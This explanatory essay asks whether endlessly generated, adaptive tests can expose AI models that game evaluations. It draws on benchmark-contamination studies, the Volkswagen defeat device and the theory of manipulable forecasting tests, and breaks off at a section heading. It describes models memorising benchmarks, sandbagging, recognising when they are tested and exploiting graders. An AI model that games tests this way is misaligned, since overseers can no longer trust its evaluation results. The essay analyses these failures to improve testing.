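# Can unbounded, adaptively generated tests defeat AI models that optimise against evaluations?

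## What it means to game an evaluation, and what an unbounded test is

Evaluating an AI system means giving it tasks, scoring its answers and drawing a conclusion about the system from the scores. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a language model can repair a bug in a large program. Others test for dangerous behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive users. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and to compete with one another, so there is constant pressure to score well. This pressure affects the people who choose the training data, and it also acts on the model directly, because training often reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score.

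Many of the best-known evaluations are *fixed suites*, finite lists of test items that stay the same each time they are used. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is one. A fixed suite is easy to rerun, and it lets people compare this year's model with last year's on equal terms. It also lets developers optimise their models against the same items for years.

*Gaming* an evaluation means passing it without having the property that its makers want to measure. Passing usually takes a high score, but in a test for dangerous capabilities a low score may clear a model for release, so a model that underperforms on purpose (called sandbagging) has also gamed the test. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) covers both cases by separating the stated criterion, the result the evaluator acts on, from the intended criterion, accurate measurement of the underlying property. A system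 games an evaluation when it satisfies the stated criterion but defeats the intended one. It can do this without having intentions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically.

### Unlimited supply and adaptivity

One obvious remedy is to stop using a fixed list of tests. A *test generator* is a program, a model or a group of people that can keep producing new test items, and *unbounded testing* uses items from a generator whose supply has no practical limit. *Adaptive testing* means choosing the next test based on how the system answered earlier ones. Real evaluations often have only one of these two properties, although a human interrogator who improvises follow-up questions provides both.

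*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes ESRRSim, a pipeline that can keep generating new tests but does not adapt them to the model being tested. One language-model agent drafts a scenario that might tempt a model into deception or some other bad behaviour. A second agent rejects drafts that are implausible or too close to earlier ones, and further agents turn the rest into prompts with scoring rubrics. The pipeline could run indefinitely, but for their benchmark the researchers generated 1,052 scenarios in advance and gave the same set to eleven models, so no model's answers affected what it saw next. A generator makes testing unbounded only while testers keep using it to produce new scenarios, so this benchmark is a fixed suite. The researchers concede that static benchmarks, including their own, "face inevitable validity decay".

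The reverse combination appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a fixed suite of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. To find out whether models had memorised the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each one over 15 turns, and GPT-5 could change its approach after every reply. The questioning was adaptive, but it was limited to the same 500 tasks.

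A supply of fresh test items makes memorised answers useless, while adaptivity lets a tester who has found a weak spot keep probing it.

### Memorisation, practice and recognition

The crudest way to game a test is to have memorised its items. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for this in base models, which are language models before the later training that turns them into assistants. They showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a HumanEval problem, then wrote out the next four in order, including the benchmark's own solutions and a typo ("examble") from the original. Across all runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong across 20 benchmarks, its average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from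 first of four models to last. The model could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems without having memorised them, so 68.6 is better read as a lower bound on its real ability than as an estimate of it.

New test items prevent models from reciting memorised answers, but developers can still train on thousands of items of the same kind. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing" and distinguish it from leakage. Their example uses MaxxBench, a benchmark that takes 89 software tasks from an existing suite and alters the requirements or the starting code. Two models scored lower on the altered tasks than on the originals: Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Familiarity may explain part of the original scores, but the altered tasks may simply be harder, and memory of the original solutions would produce a similar drop.

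It is also debatable when practice counts as gaming. If a model has practised on every kind of addition problem a generator can produce, it can add. Practice becomes gaming only when the score rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure, which is hard to detect from the score alone. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) treats this as a problem of fair comparison, since one model may beat another only because it had more exposure to the test task. The paper builds on a remedy called train-before-test, in which evaluators give every model practice on the task before comparing scores, which evens out familiarity but does not remove it.

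A system can also pass without any knowledge of the items if it can detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell testing from use. The standard illustration is Volkswagen, which from model year 2009 sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that switched between two modes. Regulators tested cars on rollers, running them through a standard sequence of speeds called a drive cycle. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the software detected tests "by recognizing the standard published drive cycles". The cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides during tests but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road.

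The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and published the discrepancy in 2014. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved from a fixed set of tests towards an open-ended one. Bunker (2015) told manufacturers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, to expect tests under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use, in addition to the standard cycles. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," the EPA official Christopher Grundler said, as quoted in Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*.

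The inputs to Volkswagen's detector included speed, engine running time, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. An endless supply of new speed sequences on the rollers would have defeated software that matched the published sequence. It would have done little against the steering-wheel cue, because nobody needs to steer a car on rollers, whatever the sequence. The road test worked because it took place in the conditions of real use, so the software could not distinguish it from ordinary driving. A generator guarantees that test items are new, but not that the test is unrecognisable.

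Ferrara applies the legal term for such software, "defeat device", to AI. A model contains one if its behaviour changes with a property of the input that distinguishes evaluation from deployment, nobody has declared the change, and the change improves the result on the stated criterion. Ferrara also counts memorised benchmarks as defeat devices, with memory serving as an implicit detector. This is coherent, but it groups problems that need different remedies, since fresh test items remove the advantage of memorisation but may not stop a model from detecting an evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting evaluations, separates these problems and calls for controls on contamination, gameability and evaluation awareness.

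Detecting the test is closely related to exploiting the *grader*, the person, program or model that scores an answer. Kovařík and colleagues cite a simulated robotic hand that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The hand ended up in positions that looked like a grasp to the people scoring it but weren't one. Researchers call it *reward-seeking* when a model chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. A system can exploit a grader without any such belief, as the robotic hand did.

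The categories overlap in practice, because a model that appears to remember a test may also know what its grader checks. Qin and colleagues gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a task that asked for a four-part harmonisation but specified no vocal ranges. When they prompted the model to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks.

### Two ways for a test to be wrong

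An *honest system* has the property under test and behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. A test can go wrong by passing a system that games it or by failing an honest one. Failing an honest system is a *false rejection*, which statisticians call a type I error. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored, because a test can simply fail every system or pass every system. A claim that a test is hard to game therefore means little unless we also know how often the test rejects honest systems.

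Coding benchmarks provide concrete examples because programs grade them and engineers can inspect those programs. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the grading tests or task description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the grading program imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. This one flaw fails a correct repair that uses any other name and passes a model that has memorised the original repair. OpenAI also found evidence that models which had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had information missing from the descriptions.

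OpenAI recommended a newer suite, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the suite's tasks are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject working code, and others have tests so thin that incomplete repairs pass. Experts could check these human-made tasks one by one because the list was finite. A generator can produce faulty items as fast as good ones, and nobody can inspect them all. If a system must pass every item, each added item raises the chance that a faulty one will reject an honest system.

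### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails a share p of all the items a generator can produce, and a tester draws n items independently at random. The system passes each item with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In a deliberately naive example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times. The company starts out thinking the assistant is equally likely to be sound or to be misaligned and write insecure code in 1% of tasks. A misaligned assistant would pass every test with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the assistant passes them all, the odds of misalignment fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

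The tester usually doesn't know p in advance and has to infer an upper limit from the number of passes. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of passing all n items solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n. So 3,000 passes without a failure put p below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the test procedure. A system with a failure rate above about 0.1% would fail at least one item in at least 95% of such test runs. This result doesn't show that the system is safe, because a failure rate of 0.1% would still produce about ten failures in ten thousand uses.

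By this formula, passing all 500 items on a test would put the failure rate below about 0.6%, if the items were a random sample of the tasks that matter. Running the same 500 again would hardly improve that bound. Getting it below one in a million takes about three million fresh items, which only a generator can provide. A tester who adapts the items to hunt for failures will generally find them sooner than one who draws at random, but the items are then no longer independent draws, so the formula can't be used to convert a clean record into a failure rate.

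Even with random draws, the bound applies only to the failure rate on test items. Extending it to real use requires assuming that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same in both. A Volkswagen diesel would have passed 3,000 runs on the rollers, or three million, and the resulting bound would have been correct for the rollers but not for the road.

The assumption of equal behaviour can hold even when a model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, notes that a high-stakes task may look like a test even in deployment. If the same tasks occur there, the model would be just as suspicious, so the test result still carries over. The problem is cues that are present only in the test environment, as the rollers were for the cars.

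The following cases test these two assumptions. The first are from forecasting, where mathematicians have proved what a test can and cannot rule out. The later ones involve language models, which can often distinguish a test from real use.

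## How an ignorant forecaster can pass a statistical test

Rain does not prove a forecaster wrong if they gave it a 30% chance. Checking probability forecasts requires a statistical test on many of them. Since the 1990s, economists and statisticians have asked whether such a test can distinguish a forecaster who knows something from one who only wants to pass. The question about AI evaluations is similar, but the forecasting version is simple enough to settle with proofs, and most of the results go against the tester.

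The setting has three parties. Nature, which stands for whatever process generates the data, produces one outcome a day, either 1 (rain) or 0 (dry). Bob states probabilities of rain. Alice compares his probabilities with the outcomes and passes or fails him. Bob may be a true expert, who knows the process and reports it honestly, or a *strategic forecaster*, who knows nothing about it and chooses his forecasts only to pass. Alice publishes her test first, so Bob knows how she will judge him.

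Alice assumes nothing about the process. Rain might be independent from day to day, or depend on the whole history of the weather in a complicated way. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, defend this starting point on the grounds that it is very hard to show that a variable like inflation follows any of the textbook processes. And if Alice knew that the outcomes were independent draws with one fixed probability, she could estimate that probability herself and wouldn't need Bob.

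She therefore wants a test that passes a true expert whatever the truth is. A test *accepts the truth* with probability 1 − ε if, for every possible process P, a forecaster who announces P passes with at least that probability when P generates the data. Such a test rejects a true expert with probability at most ε.

A test is *manipulable* if a strategic forecaster can pass it with high probability no matter what sequence of outcomes occurs. The forecaster may choose forecasts at random, and the probability is only over those random choices.

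### Calibration

The best-known test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which he forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for his other forecasts. To compute a score, Alice groups the days by forecast, measures the gap in each group between the forecast and the frequency of rain, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of days.

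Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, give a ten-day example in which each day's weather repeats the next day with probability 80%:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry | rain | rain | rain | rain |
| Truthful forecast | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
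| Coarse forecast | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Extreme forecast | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The truthful forecasts have no gap, since it rained on four of the five 80% days and one of the five 20% days. The extreme forecasts are off by 20 percentage points in both groups, so they fail if Alice tolerates a gap of 10. The coarse forecasts contain much less information than the truthful ones but also have no gap, because calibration doesn't measure how informative a forecast is.

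A true expert will almost certainly pass this test in the long run. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that if the forecasts are the true probabilities, the average forecast and the frequency of rain converge with probability one. This holds for any infinite selection of days, provided that each day is chosen using only information available the day before. Dawid found the result awkward for Bayesian theory because it implies that a forecaster with consistent beliefs must be certain of his own calibration, which no realistic forecaster is.

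A forecaster who doesn't know the long-run frequency of rain can still pass a statistical test by reacting to his own record. Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate this with a forecaster called Bob and a test weaker than calibration, which checks only whether his average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. Bob starts with 50%. After that he forecasts 100% whenever his past forecasts add up to less than the number of rainy days so far, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals then always differ by exactly one half, so after 1,000 days his average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the frequency of rain. His rule is equivalent to predicting, with certainty, that today's weather will repeat tomorrow. If rainy and dry days alternate, he still passes even though he is wrong every day after the first.

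Calibration would expose him there, because every day he called certain to be wet would be dry. Oakes (1985) showed how Nature can defeat any forecaster who follows a fixed rule without randomising. Nature works out which forecast the rule will produce and makes it rain with a different probability, so the frequency of rain on days with that forecast does not approach the forecast probability. In the simplest version, Nature makes it rain whenever the rule gives less than a 50% chance of rain and keeps the day dry otherwise.

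The result reverses if the forecaster can randomise. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that such a forecaster can bring his forecasts and the actual frequencies as close together as he likes on any sequence, without knowing anything about the process that generates it. Nature may respond to all the past weather and forecasts, but it must settle today's weather before seeing the result of today's randomisation. If Bob tosses a coin to decide between forecasting 50% and 51%, Nature can't arrange for rain to follow one forecast and not the other. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recounts that the technical report came out in 1991 and that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

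Bob's forecasts can be far from the true probabilities, so Alice might hope to catch him by adding checks. *Calibration*, a survey of this research by Foster and Vohra (2011), describes a case where two dry days and two rainy days alternate for ever, and the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. He is calibrated overall, on the odd days alone and on the even days alone. But a check restricted to days that follow two dry days exposes him, because it always rains on those days.

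Alice could keep adding checks like this one without limit, which is a form of unbounded testing, but that wouldn't protect her from an ignorant forecaster. According to the survey, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that such a forecaster can randomise so as to satisfy, in the long run, every check on any countable list (one that Alice could number 1, 2, 3 and so on). All the checks that a computer program could carry out fit on such a list. The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no date by which Bob's record must look right on a given check.

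### Beating a benchmark

Calibration may be a poor test, but *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows how a strategic forecaster can also beat a simple version of a standard alternative, which compares likelihoods. In this test, Bob announces in advance a theory that assigns a probability to every possible history of the weather. Alice has her own benchmark theory, and she passes Bob if the history that occurs was more probable under his theory than under hers.

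Ten days have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and if Alice's benchmark is a fair coin, each has probability 1/1,024. Bob picks one history at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability evenly over the others, which gives each of them probability 1/1,023, slightly more than under the benchmark. He therefore passes on every history except the one he ruled out. Whatever history Nature produces, the chance that Bob ruled it out is 1/1,024, so he passes with probability 1 − 1/1,024, or about 99.9%. Over twenty days his chance of failing drops below one in a million. The same method works against any benchmark that gives every history some probability, and over ten days Bob still passes with probability at least 1 − 1/1,024.

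A true expert can do much worse. Suppose it rains with probability 51% each day, independently, and the expert forecasts exactly that. His theory beats the fair-coin benchmark only on histories with six or more rainy days, which occur about 40% of the time. If the true probability is 50%, his theory ties with the benchmark, so he always fails.

Alice could make the test stricter by requiring Bob's theory to make the history twenty times as probable as the benchmark does. Bob could then no longer guarantee more than a 5% chance of passing, because the probabilities in any theory add up to one, so no theory can make every history twenty times as probable. But the stricter test would also fail experts whose true probabilities are close to the benchmark's. The 51% expert could never pass, since even ten rainy days are only about 1.2 times as probable under his theory as under the benchmark.

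### The general theorem

This conflict extends beyond likelihoods. Suppose that Alice must give her verdict by a day known in advance, and that her test accepts the truth with probability 1 − ε whatever the truth is. Then Bob can choose his theory at random so that he passes with probability 1 − ε, or as close to that as he likes, on every sequence. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved this for tests that use only the forecasts Bob actually issues. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, extended it to tests that examine his whole theory, including what he would have predicted if the weather had been different.

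The proof turns the test into a game between Bob and Nature. Nature picks a sequence of outcomes, Bob picks a theory, and Bob wins if the theory passes. Both may randomise.

Suppose Nature must choose its strategy first and show it to Bob. The strategy may be random, so Bob learns the probability of each sequence but not which one will occur. A random choice among sequences is a stochastic process, and Bob can therefore announce it as his theory. His theory is then correct, and Alice designed her test to accept the correct theory, so he passes with probability at least 1 − ε. Bob can do this whatever strategy Nature chooses.

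The real Bob must choose his strategy without seeing Nature's, so the next step uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has finitely many options, and both may randomise. In such a game, a player who must choose his randomised strategy first can guarantee himself as much as one who sees his opponent's randomised strategy before choosing. So if Bob has a reply worth 1 − ε to each of Nature's strategies, he has a single randomised strategy worth 1 − ε against all of them.

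The inference is sound here only because the options are finite and the players may randomise. As Hart points out, it looks like the logical blunder of concluding that one woman is the mother of all children because every child has a mother. The inference fails, for instance, when two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Any number can be beaten by a higher one, so no number beats them all.

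Nature can pick a particular sequence with certainty. Bob's strategy works against every such choice too, which is what it means for him to manipulate the test.

Bob has infinitely many theories to choose from, which leaves a technical gap in the argument. Olszewski and Sandroni fill it with Ky Fan's more general minimax theorem. The theorem requires, roughly, that a small change in Nature's odds not cause a sudden drop in Bob's chance of passing. The deadline ensures this because it makes the verdict depend on only finitely many days of weather.

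Bob has a strategy for passing because Alice has promised to pass anyone who announces the true process, and any process Nature could use is one that someone could announce. Making the test harsher doesn't separate Bob from a true expert. If Alice lets ε rise to one half, the guaranteed chance of passing falls to about one half for both of them.

Fines have the same problem. Suppose Alice offers Bob a reward worth 1 for taking a test and a penalty worth 10 for failing it, and the test rejects the truth at most 1% of the time. If Bob is an expert, he expects to gain at least 0.9, so he accepts. If he is ignorant, and pessimistic enough to judge his prospects by the worst possible sequence, he still expects to gain almost as much, so he accepts too. A penalty of 200 would deter him, but it could also deter an expert who faces the full 1% risk. In Olszewski and Sandroni's terms, a manipulable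 test can't support a screening contract, which is one that only the informed accept.

The minimax argument proves that Bob has a strategy but doesn't construct it. It can also bound how long he needs, as Hart does for calibration. If Bob knew Nature's strategy, he would forecast the true probability of rain each day, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. The rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to his calibration error, and chance fluctuations over T days add at most ½√(N/T) on average. When T = N³, the two bounds are equal and sum to 1/N. By the minimax theorem, Bob can guarantee the same total without knowing Nature's strategy. His expected error is at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days, and at most 1 point after a million. Other researchers have since worked out explicit procedures for calibration.

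Alice might respond by dropping the deadline and running the test until Bob fails. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that this gains her little within any fixed period. Any test that accepts the truth can be stopped on day m, with Bob passing if it has not rejected him by then. The shortened test rejects fewer sequences than the original, so it still accepts the truth, and it has a deadline. Bob can therefore pick any m before the first day, such as a million, and almost certainly avoid rejection through that day. Some open-ended tests can eventually reject him, as the next section explains, but Alice can't name a date by which they will.

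### Endless data and secret tests

Suppose Alice can base her verdict on an infinite record. Whether this helps depends on what Bob has to tell her. Most forecasters forecast tomorrow's weather, see what happens, and then forecast the next day's, without publishing a complete theory of the weather.

For this case, Shmaya (2008) proved in *Many inspections are manipulable* that if a test accepts the truth with probability 1 − ε, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with a probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes, even with infinite data and whatever the outcomes. The only condition is that the test is a *Borel function* of the forecasts and outcomes. Roughly, this means that Alice can build it from conditions on finitely many days by combining them with "and", "or" and "not", using at most countably many conditions at each step. Any test she is likely to write down qualifies. Shmaya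 gives an exception, but it relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them.

The earlier proof fails here because the verdict may depend on infinitely many days of weather. Shmaya replaces the single-move game with one of infinitely many rounds. In each round, Bob names a forecast while Nature picks an outcome, and then each sees what the other did. Donald Martin proved in 1998 that in games like this it doesn't matter which player commits to a strategy first, as long as the rule for deciding the winner is Borel. As before, if Bob knew Nature's strategy, he could pass by forecasting its true probabilities, so he also has a randomised strategy that passes without that knowledge. The result still holds if Alice asks for forecasts a week ahead, or any other finite number of days ahead.

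Alice might instead pick a test at random from a large stock and keep her choice secret, much as the EPA refused to tell carmakers which extra tests it would run. Olszewski and Sandroni consider this in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, for tests that judge Bob only on the forecasts he makes along the actual sequence. If the randomly chosen test accepts the truth with probability one, Bob can still randomise so that, on every sequence, he is very unlikely to announce a theory that fails. As Foster and Vohra explain in their survey, facing a secret test amounts to facing a known mixture of tests, and a mixture of tests that accept the truth also accepts the truth, so Bob can manipulate the mixture.

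This is consistent with another of Olszewski and Sandroni's results, though the two seem to conflict. They construct a stock of likelihood tests in which, whatever random strategy Bob uses, almost any test Alice draws has some sequences on which he is practically certain to fail. But those sequences differ from one test to the next. Bob would probably fail if the weather were chosen to make him fail the test Alice had drawn. The weather does not depend on her draw, so on any given sequence she is unlikely to draw a test that he fails.

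Bob does need to know, or correctly guess, the odds with which Alice draws her test. He can prepare for any one test, or any one lottery over tests, but no single strategy prepares him for all of them. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* shows this with a two-day example that has four possible histories. For each history there is a test that fails Bob only if that history occurs and his theory gave it a probability below 5/8. These tests are harsh and guarantee a true expert only a 3/8 chance of passing. Bob could guarantee himself nearly as much if he could foresee Alice's choice. But no theory can give a probability of at least 5/8 to more than one history, so however Bob randomises among theories, at least one history gets that probability no more than a quarter of the time. If Alice knows how he randomises, she can pick the test for that history, and his guaranteed chance of passing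 is then at most 1/4.

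## Forecasting tests that strategy cannot always pass

Bob can manipulate any test that accepts the truth and either has a deadline or uses only his daily forecasts. Alice can avoid this with a test that has neither feature. She asks Bob for a complete theory before the first day and can reject it on any later date.

Such a theory includes forecasts for histories that never happen. If the first ten days are wet, Alice can still look up what Bob would have forecast for day 11 after ten dry days.

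In *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) used such theories to construct the first test that accepts the truth and that no strategic forecaster can manipulate. A perfect test would also fail every wrong theory, but none exists, so they did not aim for one. Suppose Bob announces that a coin is fair and passes on some sequence. If nature was certain to produce exactly that sequence, Bob's theory was wrong and he passed anyway.

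They settled for a test that accepts each theory only on a *first-category* set of sequences, which topologists regard as small. A set is nowhere dense if every finite history has a continuation after which the sequence cannot be in the set, and a first-category set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Every theory gives probability one to some first-category set, so Alice can accept the theory on that set alone without failing a true expert. For example, the sequences in which the share of rainy days settles at 30% form a first-category set, and a theory that gives each day an independent 30% chance of rain assigns that set probability one.

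To deal with a forecaster who randomises, Dekel and Feinberg assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. It implies that some uncountable collection L of sequences shares only countably many members with any first-category set. On a sequence in L, Alice passes Bob only if his theory gave that exact sequence a positive probability. This doesn't lower a true expert's chance of passing, since it removes only countably many sequences from his acceptance set, each with probability zero. But however an ignorant forecaster randomises, his theory has a chance of giving positive probability to only countably many sequences. Since L has uncountably many members, he is certain to fail on some of them.

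### The global category test

Nobody could run this test. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that if Bob forecast a 50% chance of rain every day and the weather repeated two rainy days and a dry one for ever, no researcher could work out whether he had passed. Their paper *A Nonmanipulable Test* replaces it with the *global category test*, which has an explicit rule and doesn't need the continuum hypothesis.

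Alice starts with a numbered list of sequences, or paths, chosen so that every finite history is the beginning of at least one path. For example, she can list the sequences in which it eventually stops raining for good. At each level k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, she draws an interval around each path, containing all the sequences that agree with the path up to a certain day. That day is later at higher levels.

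If Bob's theory is a fair coin, the interval around path i at level k consists of the sequences that share its first k + i outcomes. With 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, one way of numbering the paths gives these intervals at level 3:

| i | Path i | Outcomes that fix the interval | Probability under a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000000… | 0000 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1000000… | 10000 | 1/32 |
| 3 | 0100000… | 010000 | 1/64 |
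| 4 | 1100000… | 1100000 | 1/128 |
| 5 | 0010000… | 00100000 | 1/256 |

The probabilities over the whole list add up to 1/8, and at level k they add up to 2⁻ᵏ. Alice rejects the theory if the weather is not one of the listed paths but falls into at least one interval at every level. If the weather really is a fair coin, the probability of this is at most 2⁻ᵏ for every k, so it is zero and Bob passes with probability 1.

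For any other theory, Alice makes the interval around path i just long enough that the theory gives a probability of at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ⁱ⁾ to weather that follows the path to the end of the interval and leaves it later. By the same sum, a true expert then passes with probability one, whatever the truth is.

With this list, a fair-coin theory fails when the weather keeps producing dry spells vastly longer than everything before them. After a rainy day m, the path that matches the weather so far and then stays dry has a number no higher than 2ᵐ. If it stays dry through day 2ᵐ + k, the weather is in an interval at level k. Suppose the first rainy day is day 1 and each later one's number is ten to the power of the previous one, so it rains on day 1, day 10, day ten billion, and so on. This weather reaches every level, so Bob fails.

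But he passes on the sequence that repeats two rainy days and a dry one for ever, even though a fair coin describes it very badly. Alice can fix this by adding calibration or any other test that accepts the truth. The global category test rejects a true expert with probability zero, so the combined test fails true experts no more often than the added test does alone. Bob still can't manipulate the combination.

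### Why randomising does not help

Suppose Bob chooses his theory at random, and a hostile Nature knows the probability of each choice but not which theory he chose. Each theory has a level-1 interval around the all-dry path that ends on some day. That day varies between theories and may have no upper limit, but there is some day by which the interval of Bob's theory has ended with probability at least one half. Nature keeps the weather dry from the start until after that day, then makes it rain once.

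The weather is now following a different path on the list, and Nature does the same at level 2, waiting until the interval has ended for theories with a total probability of at least 3/4. At level 3 it waits for 7/8, and so on. The chance that Bob's theory is not among them at level k is at most 2⁻ᵏ. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability one his theory is left out at only finitely many levels. An interval at a high level lies inside the lower-level intervals around the same path, so the weather has fallen into an interval at every level and Bob fails.

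Olszewski and Sandroni use the same property of lotteries to prove a stronger result. For any lottery, Bob is certain to fail on every sequence outside some first-category set.

The minimax argument fails here, as it does in the game of naming the higher whole number, because whoever commits first loses. If Bob knows how Nature chooses its dry spells, he can announce that process and pass. If Nature knows how Bob chooses his theory, it can make the dry spells longer than his theory allows for. Dekel and Feinberg attribute the difference between their test and tests such as calibration to continuity. Calibration and similar tests change gradually enough with the forecasts and the weather for the minimax theorem to apply, whereas their own test depends on features peculiar to each theory.

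### Rejection without a deadline

The full test requires an infinite record, but Alice can get verdicts in finite time if she accepts a small risk of failing a true expert. She fixes one level, say 7, and rejects Bob as soon as the weather has followed some path to the end of its level-7 interval and then left that path. A true expert fails with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Bob still can't manipulate the test, because this version rejects his theory on every sequence where the full test would, and on some others.

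Alice cannot, however, pass him in finite time. Whatever has happened so far, the weather could continue in a way that would lead her to reject his theory. Dekel and Feinberg prove that this is unavoidable for tests like theirs. If Alice passed a theory after a finite record, she would pass it under too many false descriptions of the weather.

This version can support a screening contract, which a manipulable test can't. With the previous section's reward of 1 and penalty of 10, an expert expects to gain at least 0.92, so he accepts the contract. An ignorant forecaster who judges his prospects by the worst possible sequence expects to lose 9, so he declines. But Olszewski and Sandroni assume that the ignorant forecaster doesn't discount the future, so a penalty in the distant future deters him as much as an immediate one. They also concede that a less pessimistic ignorant forecaster might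 accept.

The open horizon and the advance commitment only work together, at least for ordinary tests that accept every possible truth:

| What Bob submits | Alice must decide by a fixed date | Alice may reject on any date |
|---|---|---|
| Daily forecasts | Bob can manipulate every test | Bob can manipulate every test |
| A complete theory in advance | Bob can manipulate every test | Bob cannot manipulate some tests |

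Alice must also use the theory's predictions about the distant future. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that Bob can manipulate any test in which a rejection on day n depends only on his forecasts for days up to n. The global category test avoids this because the length of an interval depends on the probability, under Bob's theory, that the weather will leave the path at any later time.

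Shmaya gives an example in which Bob, instead of describing the whole future, states a probability each day for a single event, such as rain falling on infinitely many days. He passes if his probabilities approach 100% when the event occurs and 0% when it doesn't. A true expert passes with probability one, but for any strategy Bob could use without knowing the true probabilities, there is a sequence on which he passes with probability at most one half. In such a sequence, it stays dry until Bob has probably gone below 50%, then rains for one day, and the pattern repeats. If he stops going below 50%, it stays dry for ever and he fails because his probabilities don't approach 0%. If he keeps going below 50%, it rains infinitely often and he fails because his probabilities don't approach 100%. No finite record can show whether the event occurs, because it depends on the whole infinite sequence.

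### How little the guarantee promises

Olszewski and Sandroni claim that Alice's test can expose an ignorant forecaster. They do not claim that it is likely to, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth.

One of their results shows that Bob can sometimes pass without knowing the truth. Suppose he thinks the weather follows one of a hundred processes but has no idea which. He can announce the average of all hundred as his theory. The global category test would reject him with probability zero if the average were the truth. Each process makes up 1% of the average, so the probability of rejection is also zero whichever of the hundred is correct. Olszewski and Sandroni prove a similar result for any test that accepts the truth with high probability. Bob can randomise so that he is unlikely to fail under any process on a finite list.

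The averaging argument also works for an infinite numbered list of processes, as long as each one gets some weight. The list could include every process that a computer program can simulate. Bob might not be able to calculate the average, but if he could, the global category test could expose him only if no program could simulate the weather.

The forecaster is also certain to fail on a topologically "large" set of sequences, but topological size has little to do with probability. If each day independently has a 30% chance of rain, the share of rainy days settles at 30% with probability one, yet the sequences in which this happens form a topologically small set. A large set can therefore have probability zero under every process that anyone would consider. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, use the same notion of size and acknowledge that it does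 not give the probability of discrediting a false expert.

Dekel and Feinberg had doubts too, because their proofs don't need the data to arrive day by day and would work just as well for a single number with infinitely many decimal places. They found it surprising, "perhaps too strong", that someone could learn so much about a distribution from one data point.

Their approach also excludes some people who can forecast. A forecaster who correctly predicts tomorrow's weather by intuition can't take the test if she has no complete theory to submit.

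### Restricting the theories

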